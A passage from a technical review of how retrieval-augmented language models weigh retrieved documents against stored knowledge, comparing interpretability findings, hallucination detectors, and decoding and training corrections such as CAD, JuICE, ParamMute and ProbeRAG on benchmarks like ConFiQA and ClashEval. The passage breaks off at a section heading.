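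ReDeEP's scores also separated hallucinated from truthful responses on Mistral-7B, with an AUC of 0.76 on RAGTruth and 0.79 on a second dataset. The scores therefore have some predictive value beyond the Llama models, although these results don't establish what the scores measure.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found nearly the reverse for feed-forward layers. They had two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, write reports from up to 15 documents and cite a source for each statement. At the token where the model wrote the source's number, they measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward layer added. In both models, the vectors were longer for correct citations. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the layers were confirming what attention had found. ReDeEP's original scores did poorly on this task, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

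The two results don't directly contradict each other. The model could not have learned a source's number in training, and the length of a vector is a different measure from the change in the prediction. The study also had only about 100 wrong citations per model. It does show, however, that strong feed-forward output is not in itself a sign that memory is overriding the document.

Averaging over a whole response may hide such differences. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large feed-forward contribution is normal for a word such as "the" but suspicious for a name. It divides each token's probability among seven sources and finds that the model's final rescaling step also helps predict hallucinations. When that step contributed a lot to the probability of numbers, a response was more likely to be hallucinated in Llama-2-7B but less likely in Llama-2-13B. Because this signal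 reversed between two sizes of the same model, a pattern found only in Llama-2-7B is a weak basis for a general account.

### The same building, named or pictured

Paraselli and colleagues studied models that take both text and images. They compiled 37,970 conflict pairs, each combining a fact about a celebrity, building or artwork with a text that contradicts it. A prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo and then ask which country the building is in. One version of the question names the building and the other shows a picture of it, but the false statement is text in both.

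They kept a pair only if the model could name the subject of the picture and, without the false text, could give the true fact when given either the name or the picture. This left 1,528 pairs for Gemma-3-12B, including 224 about the locations of buildings. A wrong answer about a pictured building was therefore unlikely to come from not knowing the building.

The table shows the percentage of stored answers for the three kinds of fact with the largest gaps, first when the question gave a name and then when it showed a picture.

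| Model | Building's country | Artwork's artist | Celebrity's occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 / 83.0 | 5.6 / 37.4 | 9.7 / 24.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6 / 2.9 | 13.1 / 6.7 | 11.6 / 13.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8 / 98.9 | 25.9 / 74.5 | 48.9 / 77.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91.1 / 98.3 | 37.4 / 84.7 | 59.8 / 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 / 34.8 | 4.0 / 52.2 | 25.6 / 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.9 / 83.4 | 24.2 / 63.6 | 43.0 / 59.9 |
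| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2 / 55.5 | 14.5 / 24.5 | 14.4 / 21.6 |

When asked about the locations of buildings, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer to 5 of 224 questions that named the building and 186 of 224 that showed a picture of it. Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap between names and pictures. The larger Qwen and Ministral models still gave the stored answer more often for pictures, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two Gemma models. For some other facts, such as celebrities' birth years, most models showed little or no gap.

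A model may infer some facts from visual clues in a picture. A basketball shirt can suggest a celebrity's occupation, and a building's surroundings may suggest its country. A model is less likely to infer an artist from visual clues alone. Paraselli and colleagues analysed occupations, countries and artists separately and found similar internal patterns for all three.

### How the document holds back recall

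To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues intervened in the three smallest models at the tokens of the name or the picture. They measured the stored answer's lead over the document answer:

$$M = \log P(\text{stored}) - \log P(\text{document})$$

They first removed the feed-forward layers at those tokens, five consecutive layers at a time. With pictures, removing early layers in Gemma and Qwen, or roughly layers 9–14 in Ministral, moved the models strongly towards the document answer, but the effect was much smaller with names.

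This result alone doesn't show that the removed layers stored the building's country. A model also needs its early layers to recognise the picture. If it could no longer identify the building, the text would be almost its only source for the country.

The smaller effect with names could mean that feed-forward layers always contribute less when a subject is named, or that the document was already holding them back. To separate these explanations, the researchers used three runs for each question:

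1. **Clean run.** The model answers normally, and they save the feed-forward outputs at the name or picture.
2. **Masked run.** From the first layer up to a chosen one, the name or picture can't attend to the document. The rest of the prompt still can.
3. **Restored run.** The mask stays in place, but the feed-forward layers at the name or picture receive their saved outputs from the clean run.

With names, the masked run moved the models strongly towards the stored answer, and the restored run removed most of that shift. Attention was still blocked in the restored run, so the shift must have come mainly from a change in the feed-forward outputs. Attention to the document had apparently been keeping the feed-forward layers from supplying the stored fact. With pictures, masking had little effect, so the document had not been suppressing recall much.

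Paraselli and colleagues propose that this suppression does not occur with pictures because the model recognises them too slowly. A name is already text, so the model can quickly match it to the same name in the document. The model needs several layers to convert a picture into a form that matches text, and by then the feed-forward layers have recalled the fact.

They tested this by *back-patching*, which lets the model start with the picture already processed. They took the picture's hidden states from a late layer of a run without the false text and inserted them into the first layer of a run with the false text. The share of stored answers fell to near the level for names, although in Ministral this happened only with states from the later layers. However, the first layer does not normally receive late-layer states, so the share may have fallen because the early feed-forward layers could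 not recall anything from them. This explanation would be much less plausible if the model could still recall the fact from a back-patched picture when the prompt had no document.

Another experiment changed only the prompt, replacing the building's name in the false statement with its picture. Questions that gave a name now produced more stored answers, and questions that showed the identical picture produced fewer. This reduction was smaller when the question used a different picture of the same building. Pictures are therefore not always at a disadvantage. The model seems to give fewer stored answers when it can easily match the subject of the question to the subject of the document.

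Gemma-3-27B also fits the explanation. Masking attention moved the model towards the stored answer for both names and pictures, so in this model the document seems to limit recall in both cases.

The proposed timing seems to conflict with earlier work that Paraselli and colleagues cite, which found that models often fail to recall facts about pictured subjects because they recognise the subjects too late for the early feed-forward layers to help. The proposal requires recognition to come too late for the document to suppress recall but early enough for recall to happen. Both could be true if a picture's early states identify the building well enough to trigger the stored fact before they resemble its written name.

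### Why step-by-step reasoning left the gap

If the model writes out the building's name, it could match one name to another, which might solve the problem. Paraselli and colleagues had the models identify the subject, consider the text and their own knowledge in three or four sentences, and then answer. The table shows the percentage of stored answers. The figures without reasoning are calculated from the changes the study reports.

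| Model | Name, without reasoning | Name, with reasoning | Picture, without reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.4 | 15.3 | 35.6 | 42.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 | 15.2 | 31.7 | 31.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.1 | 2.5 | 62.0 | 33.1 |

Reasoning made Ministral follow the document far more often, but the increase was about the same for names and pictures, so the 30-point gap between them remained. Gemma's gap narrowed mainly because it gave its stored answer more often when given names.

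Paraselli and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model fails to suppress recall. Suppression may fail because the model writes the name after processing the picture, so the name can't change the picture's hidden states. If those states already contain the stored country, attention heads can still fetch it when the model writes its answer.

The prompt may also have limited what reasoning could do, because it told the models to consider their own knowledge and gave two worked examples, one answered from memory and one from the text. A model could identify the building, notice the conflict and reasonably decide that the Eiffel Tower is not in Tokyo. The experiment shows that this form of reasoning doesn't remove the gap, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning under an instruction to follow the document.

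### Late overwriting or failed suppression

The accounts given by Ma and colleagues and by Paraselli and colleagues can predict the same answer. In the earlier example, a late feed-forward unit at "year" lowered 1980's lead by 6. Suppose the unit instead sits in an early layer at the words "right to buy", and a head later carries its output to "year", where it again lowers the lead by 6. The final lead is −2 in both cases, but on the second account the error began when attention to the document failed to reduce the unit's activation from 3 to 1.

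The logit-lens counts in CoRect can't tell these apart. If 1980 leads at "year" after layer 20 and loses after layer 25, a feed-forward layer may have recalled 1979 there, or a head may have delivered a date recalled much earlier. Other tests could help:

| Test on a failed answer | Late overwriting predicts | Failed early suppression predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Measure which late step lowers 1980's lead | The feed-forward step | The attention step |
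| Remove late feed-forward output at "year" | 1980 often wins | Little change |
| Remove early feed-forward output at "right to buy" | Little change | 1980 often wins |
| Put the question before the document | Little change | 1979 wins more often |

The last test works because a question placed before the document can't attend to it, so the document can't suppress recall at the question's words. Blocking attention from "right to buy" to "year" would be less useful because it could weaken recall under either explanation. Late feed-forward layers also need information about which scheme the question concerns.

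*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that training a model to copy from its documents hardly changed its hidden states for document knowledge but substantially changed those for stored knowledge. The researchers conclude that the model became more faithful by suppressing memory, without representing the documents any better. Their evidence is a set of plots that compress the hidden states to a few dimensions, and it doesn't show at which layer or token the suppression happens.

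Both failures could occur in the same model. Paraselli and colleagues have the stronger causal evidence, because restoring the feed-forward outputs reversed the effect of the mask, but it mainly explains how a document succeeds when the subject is named and why it fails when the subject is pictured. Ordinary RAG failures, such as the right-to-buy error, involve names. Ministral-3-8B gave the stored country for 89% of named buildings. Slow recognition of pictures can't explain those answers, so they would be good cases for the tests in the table.

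## Detecting the failure and correcting it

A RAG system can deal with an integration failure by detecting the bad answer and withholding it, or by changing the model's computation so that the retrieved evidence has more influence. Most of these methods need access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model only through a company's servers don't have.

### Detecting a bad answer

Sun and colleagues combined their context and knowledge scores into a detector called ReDeEP, which gives each token $t$ in a response the score

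$$H_t = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{\,l} - \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{\,l,h}$$

$P$ measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction, and $E$ measures how closely the text a head attends to resembles what the model is writing. $F$ is a set of late feed-forward layers, and $A$ is a set of copying heads. A regression on annotated responses sets the positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In an invented example with both weights at 1, $P$ values that add up to 0.9 and $E$ values that add up to 0.4 give a token a score of 0.5, while sums of 0.3 and 0.8 give a score of −0.5. The response's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

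A second version compares whole chunks of the response with the document chunks that received the most attention. The table compares the AUC of both versions with that of the best other detector Sun and colleagues tested, on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a second dataset with accurate documents.

| Model | RAGTruth, token / chunk | RAGTruth, best other | Dolly, token / chunk | Dolly, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
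| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.70 |

The lead on RAGTruth is small, and neither version is always better. Four of the weaker detectors have identical scores for both Llama-2 models, probably because of a copying error, but this doesn't affect the best scores in the table.

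An AUC of 0.75 is also too low for a system to block answers automatically. At that AUC, a threshold that catches roughly 70% of bad answers can wrongly flag about a third of good ones. If 10% of answers are bad, only about one in five flagged answers would be bad.

Guo and colleagues instead classify the attribution graph behind an answer. Their classifier receives the type of each node, its number of connections, the strength of each edge and six summary measures, such as the length of the longest chain of influence. For each of three datasets, they used 250 right and 250 wrong answers for training and validation, and 250 of each for testing. The classifier was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was right.

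That figure may be a relative gain, since the same paper describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as 9%. An 8-billion-parameter model's assessment of its own answer is also a weak standard. Guo and colleagues did not compare their classifier with ReDeEP. They trained and tested the classifier on the same dataset each time, so it may have learned features, such as the length of the reasoning, that would not carry over to other questions.

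Both detectors need the model's weights, and building a graph also requires a trained substitute for every feed-forward layer. Neither specifically identifies integration failures. ReDeEP looks for statements that the document contradicts or doesn't support, while the graph classifier looks for wrong answers, including those where the search missed the evidence. If either flagged the answer 1979, a developer still wouldn't know whether the model had encoded 1980.

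### Correcting the output scores

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which changes only the final scores. The model runs once with the document and once without it, and CAD combines the two scores for each possible next token:

$$z_{\text{CAD}} = (1+a)\,z_{\text{with}} - a\,z_{\text{without}}$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the correction. The table works through the right to buy question with invented scores.

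| Scores | 1980 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| With the document | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Without the document | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| CAD with $a = 1$ | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The document raised the score of 1980 by 1.5 and lowered the score of 1979 by 0.5, which was not enough to change the answer. CAD adds both changes a second time, which makes 1980 about 4.5 times as probable as 1979. Any $a$ above 0.25 would put 1980 ahead.

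CAD amplifies every change the document causes, including unhelpful ones. Suppose the model already answers correctly with 1980, which scores 4.0 both with and without the document. The document also mentions a reform in 1988, which raises that year's score from 1.0 to 3.0. With $a = 1$, 1980 stays at 4.0 and 1988 rises to 5.0, so CAD replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

Results from Ma and colleagues fit this trade-off. With Mistral-7B, CAD raised the share of correct answers from 44.5% to 65.7% on NQ-Swap's substituted passages but lowered it from 46.3% to 33.5% on ordinary Natural Questions passages. AdaCAD, which adapts CAD's strength to the degree of conflict, scored 64.0% on NQ-Swap and 44.6% on Natural Questions, so it kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. With Llama-3-8B, however, AdaCAD gained only 7 points on NQ-Swap, compared with 19 for CAD. A newer variant,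 *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), also aims to prevent such losses.

The results on summaries are mixed as well. Shi and colleagues report a 14.3% gain in factuality for a LLaMA model. When Ma and colleagues applied CAD to Llama-3-8B, its score for agreement with the source text fell from 91.5 to 76.9 on summaries of one set of news articles but rose from 43.7 to 50.3 on summaries of dialogues.

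### Removing heads or running the model twice

Jin and colleagues' method, PH3, sets the outputs of selected attention heads to zero. As Li and colleagues showed, a head can change sides when an earlier head is removed. Their own method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), tries to avoid this problem:

1. Scale each head's output up or down on four example questions with different kinds of conflict.
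2. Keep about five heads that push the answer the right way in every kind of conflict.
3. Run the prompt normally and save those heads' outputs.
4. Run it again, adding a multiple of each saved output to the same head's new output. The multiple can be negative.

The earlier two-head example shows why the saved outputs help. The second head originally contributes 7.4 to the document answer and 2.7 to the stored answer. Once the first head is gone, it contributes about 1 and 2.7. If the aim is to restore the stored answer, setting the second head to zero destroys both contributions. Subtracting its *saved* output instead gives about 1 − 7.4 = −6.4 for the document answer and 2.7 − 2.7 = 0 for the stored answer, so the stored answer wins. (This ignores a scaling factor that changes between the runs.)

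The table shows the average accuracy of Gemma-2b on six kinds of fact when the correct answer was always the stored one.

| Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuICE's heads, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

The second run accounts for some of the improvement, since the version without it used the same kind of heads. JuICE also avoided PH3's 17-point loss on questions with no conflict.

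RAG usually needs the opposite correction, towards the document. In that direction, JuICE raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on five tests from 43.4% to 66.8%, while CAD reached 51.2% and PH3 55.6%. Much of JuICE's lead comes from tasks such as giving a familiar proverb an unusual ending. On NQ-Swap, the only one of the five tests built from question-answering passages, JuICE scored 35.3% and CAD 34.7%. The gap on NQ-Swap was similarly small for Gemma-2b, but JuICE led by 20 points with Llama-2-7B.

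### Turning down feed-forward layers

Sun and colleagues apply a correction when a token's ReDeEP score exceeds a threshold. Their method multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the suspect feed-forward layers by a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the heads gave 1980 a lead of 4 and a feed-forward layer subtracted 6. Multiplying the heads' contribution by 1.2 and the layer's by 0.5 changes the result from −2 to 4.8 − 3 = 1.8, which puts 1980 ahead.

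GPT-4o compared responses with and without this correction, and its judgements suggest that the correction reduced hallucinations somewhat. Because the method changes heads and feed-forward layers together, the result can't show which change helped.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, weaken feed-forward layers on every token. In a chosen layer, the output becomes

$$u = \lambda \sum_i m_i v_i$$

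where the sum is the layer's normal output. At $\lambda = 0$, the layer adds nothing. To choose layers, they compared the share of active units in responses that agreed with a document and responses that contradicted it. They then set $\lambda$ to 0 in the eight layers where contradictory responses had the largest excess of active units.

They also trained the weakened model with two objectives. One rewards the right answer when the document is present. The other penalises the model unless the right answer is much more probable with the document than without it:

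$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ the document, $y$ the right answer and $\gamma$ the required gap. The model can reduce this penalty by making better use of the document, but also by getting worse at recalling the answer from memory. It apparently did some of both. After training, the right answer became extremely improbable without a document.

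CoRect, Ma and colleagues' method, makes a narrower change. It first selects a token that the document appears to support, by comparing the model's predictions with and without the prompt's content and checking how much attention the token receives in the document. If $w$ is that token's vocabulary vector, CoRect looks for every feed-forward output $u_l$ with $u_l \cdot w < 0$ and adds

$$\phi_l = -\alpha\,\frac{u_l \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

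Suppose $w = (2, 0)$ and $u_l = (-3, 1)$. Their dot product is −6, so the layer lowers the token's score by 6. With $\alpha = 1$, the patch is (3, 0) and the corrected output is (0, 1), which no longer affects the score. With $\alpha = 2$, the corrected output is (3, 1), which raises the score by 6.

CoRect's test for suppression ignores the competing answer. If a layer lowers the score for 1980 by 1 and the score for 1979 by 3, it helps 1980, yet CoRect would treat it as suppressing 1980. If a layer raises the score for 1979 by 5 and leaves the score for 1980 unchanged, CoRect would not correct it, although it could easily cause the error.

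CoRect still did well in Ma and colleagues' comparison. The table shows exact-match percentages for Llama-3-8B. The average covers six datasets, including the three shown.

| Method | Natural Questions | NQ-Swap | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.7 | 60.7 | 39.5 | 63.1 |
| CAD | 68.2 | 80.1 | 36.4 | 66.6 |
| COIECD | 60.2 | 70.4 | 37.1 | 64.2 |
| CoRect | 71.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 68.5 |

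COIECD is a method related to CAD that tries to intervene only when it detects a conflict. CoRect had no advantage over CAD on the substituted passages, but it did better than the uncorrected model in cases where CAD and COIECD did worse than that model.

### Giving the question more influence, or less

Guo and colleagues concluded that models often match text superficially because the question has too little influence early on. In the early layers, they therefore multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved passages. In the later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated answer by 1.5.

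On the 667 MuSiQue questions with supporting and distracting passages, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers. Guo and colleagues appear to have chosen the changes based on these same questions, so accuracy could rise less on new ones. They also report only the combined effect of the changes, and much of it might come simply from halving attention to a set of passages that includes distractors.

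Teng (2026), in *GRIP*, starts from the opposite diagnosis. On this account, the question dominates the model's internal state and leaves little room for the evidence. GRIP keeps full access to the question but forces evidence through a very narrow channel. At each of two reasoning steps, it retrieves ten passages, extracts a short span from one of them and checks that the passage supports the span. It then compresses the span to four numbers and adds random noise:

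$$z = B(p) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I_4)$$

Here $p$ is the span, $B$ is a small trained network and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. Teng argues that because the question reaches the model by another route, training should push this channel to carry only information the question does not supply.

On HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B scored 76.5% with GRIP and 69.3% when it received the same kind of span as ordinary text. The share of unsupported claims fell from 28.7% to 8.6%, or to 10.1% according to an independent checker. (The ordinary-text version has exactly the same accuracy and error rate on StrategyQA, so one of those pairs may be a copying error.)

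Teng offers a measurement in support of the diagnosis. The estimated information shared by the question and the evidence representation was 14.8 bits in ordinary RAG and 0.47 bits in GRIP. But the narrow channel makes a drop unavoidable. Its capacity is at most

$$\tfrac{4}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \tfrac{P}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $P$ is the signal's power. When both $P$ and $\sigma^2$ are 1, this is 2 bits, enough to choose among four equally likely options. Such a channel could not carry 14.8 bits about the question whether or not the question had been dominating anything.

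The same limit raises a doubt about how GRIP answers. The model receives each span as text only after the step that uses it, so the final step gets its own span only through the channel. Two bits could help a model choose between 1979 and 1980 if it already gave both a high probability, but they could not specify an unfamiliar year. Teng acknowledges that the compression can lose rare names and replace them with common ones, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to supply facts the model hasn't learned.

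Replacing the channel's contents with those from other questions cut GRIP's accuracy by 35.3 points and the ordinary-text version's by 7.5. This shows that GRIP depends on the channel, though the mismatched signal could also have misled it. Teng acknowledges that the proposed mechanism is unproved.

The two diagnoses concern different measurements, so they don't directly contradict each other. Guo and colleagues track how strongly the question's words influence one another and the answer, while Teng measures how well the evidence representation predicts the question. A high value on Teng's measure may even be useful, since the model has to relate a passage to the question to pick out the relevant date. Applying both corrections to the same failed answers, and measuring both quantities before and after, would show whether either diagnosis describes those failures.

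### Training models to follow the document

Context-DPO, the training method of Bi and colleagues, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. One reply, $y_w$, follows the document, and the other, $y_l$, follows memory. Let $g(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a reply $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

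Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the original model. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the two models may drift apart. At the start they are equal, so the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of "1980" and halves that of "1979", then with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the document is correct.

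ProbeRAG, the method in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, tries to direct training at the conflict itself. GPT-4o splits the document into single statements, and a similarity search keeps those closest to the question. The conflict probe described earlier marks the statements that contradict the model's knowledge. The model then learns to answer correctly while attending to the marked statements:

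$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

The second term is the average of 1 minus the attention weight that later tokens place on marked ones. Results were best with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Larger values further increased attention to the marked conflicting statements but lowered accuracy.

### Results on common tests

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* compares several of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the document's. The prompt in the second row presents the document as someone's opinion and asks what that person would say.

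| Method | ConFiQA, one false fact | ConFiQA, several false facts | FaithEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain document | 49.0 | 22.5 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Opinion prompt | 67.4 | 57.3 | 15.1 | 47.7 |
| CAD | 38.1 | 11.4 | 42.7 | 41.8 |
| COIECD | 60.1 | 24.0 | 41.3 | 50.3 |
| ParamMute | 73.2 | 60.9 | 56.2 | 48.5 |
| Context-DPO | 76.7 | 67.7 | 53.7 | 45.8 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 87.7 | 64.4 | 53.3 |

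All the trained methods learned from a separate part of ConFiQA, which helps explain their large gains on its test questions. Context-DPO's 45-point gain on questions with several false facts almost disappears on FaithEval and SQuAD. ProbeRAG improved on every test, but by only 7 to 11 points outside ConFiQA.

Some of the competing methods may work better than these results suggest. Context-DPO changed Qwen3-8B's scores by at most 0.3 points, which suggests that the training barely altered that model. CAD lowered scores on ConFiQA, where it should help, although it raised them on NQ-Swap in tests by Ma and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

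Huang and colleagues got quite different results on the same benchmark with the slightly older Llama-3-8B. On questions with several false facts, COIECD raised the share of document answers from 4.5% to 57.1%, a gain of 53 points compared with 1.5 in the table above. ParamMute beat Context-DPO by 7 points, but trails it by 7 in the table. Huang and colleagues had not trained ParamMute on ConFiQA, and they scored answers differently, so the rankings depend partly on choices that have little to do with the methods.

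In their tests, ParamMute's effect also depended heavily on the type of document. On ConFiQA, where the documents are false, it raised the share of answers that followed the document by an average of 55 percentage points. The gain was only 6 points on CoFaithfulQA, a benchmark they built from cases where an accurate document contradicts the model's wrong stored answer. CoFaithfulQA is much closer to the right to buy error. It left less room for improvement, since the unmodified model already followed the document 63% of the time, but a gain on ConFiQA is still a poor predictor of the benefit for an ordinary RAG system.

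*CUB* (Hagström, Kim et al., 2025) is the broadest comparison by researchers who were not mainly promoting their own method. They tested seven techniques on 11 models, though not every technique on every model. Each question came with a relevant, conflicting or irrelevant document. With an irrelevant document, a model scored a point only if it gave the same answer as it had without any document.

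Several techniques brought models close to a perfect score on CounterFact, a set of single-sentence contradictions. They helped much less on Natural Questions and on DRUID, a fact-checking dataset with evidence from the web. Averaged over all three kinds of document, every technique's net gain on those two datasets was close to zero. PH3 made models follow conflicting documents more often but also made irrelevant ones more distracting. ACD, a variant of CAD designed to resist irrelevant text, had the reverse effect.

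The best combinations of model and technique on Natural Questions show the same trade-off. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B scored 74% with relevant and conflicting documents but 46% with irrelevant ones. A 7B version that separately judged the document's relevance and its own answer's faithfulness scored 59% and 73%, respectively. DRUID provides little evidence about performance with irrelevant documents, because only about 17 of its 4,302 test examples contain one.

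Hagström and colleagues did not test CAD itself, ParamMute, CoRect, JuICE, GRIP, Context-DPO or ProbeRAG. Their scoring also gives a model no credit for declining to answer when the document is irrelevant, though some users would prefer that to an answer from memory.

### What the corrections cost

The table lists what each method requires.

| Method | Access and preparation | Extra work for each answer |
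|---|---|---|
| CAD | Scores for all possible next tokens | A second run without the document |
| PH3 | Weights and about 200 examples | None |
| JuICE | Weights, four examples and a validation set | A second run |
| ReDeEP's correction | Weights and annotated responses | Scoring every token |
| ParamMute | Weights and training | None |
| CoRect | Weights | A second run and changes at many layers |
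| Guo and colleagues' correction | Attention weights | Very little |
| GRIP | Training for 20 passes through the data | Extraction, checking and compression at each step |
| Context-DPO | Weights and pairs of replies | None |
| ProbeRAG | Weights, training and a probe | Splitting the document and probing each statement |

A second run does not have to double the computation, because a system can reuse some of it, according to Ma and colleagues. ProbeRAG also depends on an outside model to split documents. When Llama-3-8B replaced GPT-4o for this step, the score on ConFiQA questions with several false facts fell from 87.7% to 82.4%.

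Correction methods can also lower accuracy where there is no conflict to correct, as CAD did on ordinary passages and PH3 did on undisputed facts. The comparison in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* can't measure this loss, since even its version of SQuAD contains planted conflicts. Its high scores on ConFiQA also directly measure a drawback, because a model that scores 87.7% there has repeated the document's false answer 87.7% of the time.

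### Whether success confirms the diagnosis

A correction can work even if its inventors are wrong about the cause of the failure. Huang and colleagues' experiments with parts of ParamMute are a useful test of this possibility. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over CoFaithfulQA's six datasets.

| Version | Document answers | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.4 | 10.9 |
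| Selected feed-forward layers off, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Training, selected feed-forward layers off | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Training, random feed-forward layers off | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Training, attention layers off | 68.4 | 6.8 |

Turning off the selected layers, without changing any weights, made the model answer from its documents nearly as often as training did. But training left every layer active, so a model can follow its documents without those layers being turned off.

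The comparison with random layers is less informative than it looks. Training alone reached 69.5%, so turning off random layers lowered the score by 1.8 points, while turning off the selected layers did not lower it. The selected layers may simply be the least necessary ones. Turning off random layers *without* training would be a better control.

The way Huang and colleagues chose the layers is another reason for doubt. They labelled an answer unfaithful if a document contradicted it, but the model had given these answers with no document in the prompt. The layers may therefore be especially active when the model's memory is wrong, whether or not they override any evidence.

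ProbeRAG's results also depend only partly on detecting conflicts. On ConFiQA questions with several false facts, the full method scored 87.7%, and the version without the conflict probe still scored 79.3%. Most of the 65-point gain over a plain document therefore didn't depend on identifying which statements conflicted with the model's memory. The probe mattered more on FaithEval, where removing it lowered the score from 64.4% to 47.6%, below the 53.1% for a plain document. A probe that guessed at random was no better than having none, so the probe's accuracy seems to matter there.

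CoRect's success is the weakest evidence about cause, because its patch always adds to the chosen token's direct score. Ma and colleagues report that the layers CoRect selects include over 70% of those that causal tracing identifies as harmful, but a method that selects many layers will include most of the harmful ones anyway. They also found that the patch worked better than forcing the model to output the chosen token, which in one example produced "Ciff Richard" instead of "Cliff Richard". That is a good reason to prefer a gentler adjustment, but it doesn't show that the adjustment has to cancel feed-forward output.

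A successful patch also would not show whether the error came from late overwriting or from the failed early suppression that Paraselli and colleagues describe, because raising the score of 1980 at "year" could correct the answer in either case. A fairer test would add the same total push towards 1980 at layers where the feed-forward output does not oppose it. If that corrected just as many answers, CoRect's success would not be evidence that feed-forward layers had caused the errors.

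## When the retrieved document is wrong

Most corrections that make a model rely more on a retrieved document do so whether the document is true or false. Suppose a second model has learned the correct year for right to buy, 1980, but the search returns a page that gives 1979. If the model answers 1979, it has followed the retrieved page, as it should have in the original example, but this time the answer is wrong. The page may contain a mistake or be out of date, or someone may have planted it.

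### Two kinds of error

The table shows the four outcomes when exactly one of the two sources is right.

| | Document right, memory wrong | Document wrong, memory right |
|---|---|---|
| **Model follows the document** | Correct answer | Harmful reliance |
| **Model keeps its stored answer** | Ignored evidence | Correct answer |

The rate at which a model follows documents combines a success, following a correct document, with an error, following a wrong one. ConFiQA and ParaConflict test only cases where the document is wrong. ParaConflict rewards the true answer, so a model that knew the facts could get a perfect score by ignoring every document.

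Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a text that contained the answer, and they also made versions in which the answer was wrong by a little or a lot. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent. The first column covers questions on which only the document was right, and the other two cover questions on which only the model's own answer was right. Some replies matched neither the document nor the model's own answer.

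| Model | Followed a right document | Followed a wrong document | Kept a right stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3 | 79.3 | 52.9 | 20.8 |

If both kinds of conflict are equally common, GPT-4o follows the document about 76% of the time and Claude Opus about 61%. Opus still answers correctly more often, in 74% of cases compared with 62% for GPT-4o.

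An equal split is probably unrealistic, though. Let $p$ be the share of conflicts in which the document is right. Opus answers correctly in $0.901p + 0.585(1-p)$ of conflicts, while a model that always followthe document would be right in $p$ of them. Always following the document is better once $p$ exceeds about 0.86. The value of $p$ depends on the model as well as the documents, because a model with a poor memory will be wrong in more of the conflicts.

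One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for a certain kind of agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It switched to 30 or 45 mg when the retrieved text gave that dose, but kept its own answer when the text gave 300 mg. Across the dataset, models followed a text less often when its value was further from their own answer, and when they had assigned that answer a higher probability. Both tendencies help against gross errors, but they are much less useful when the two answers are as close as 1979 and 1980.

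### Training a model to resist

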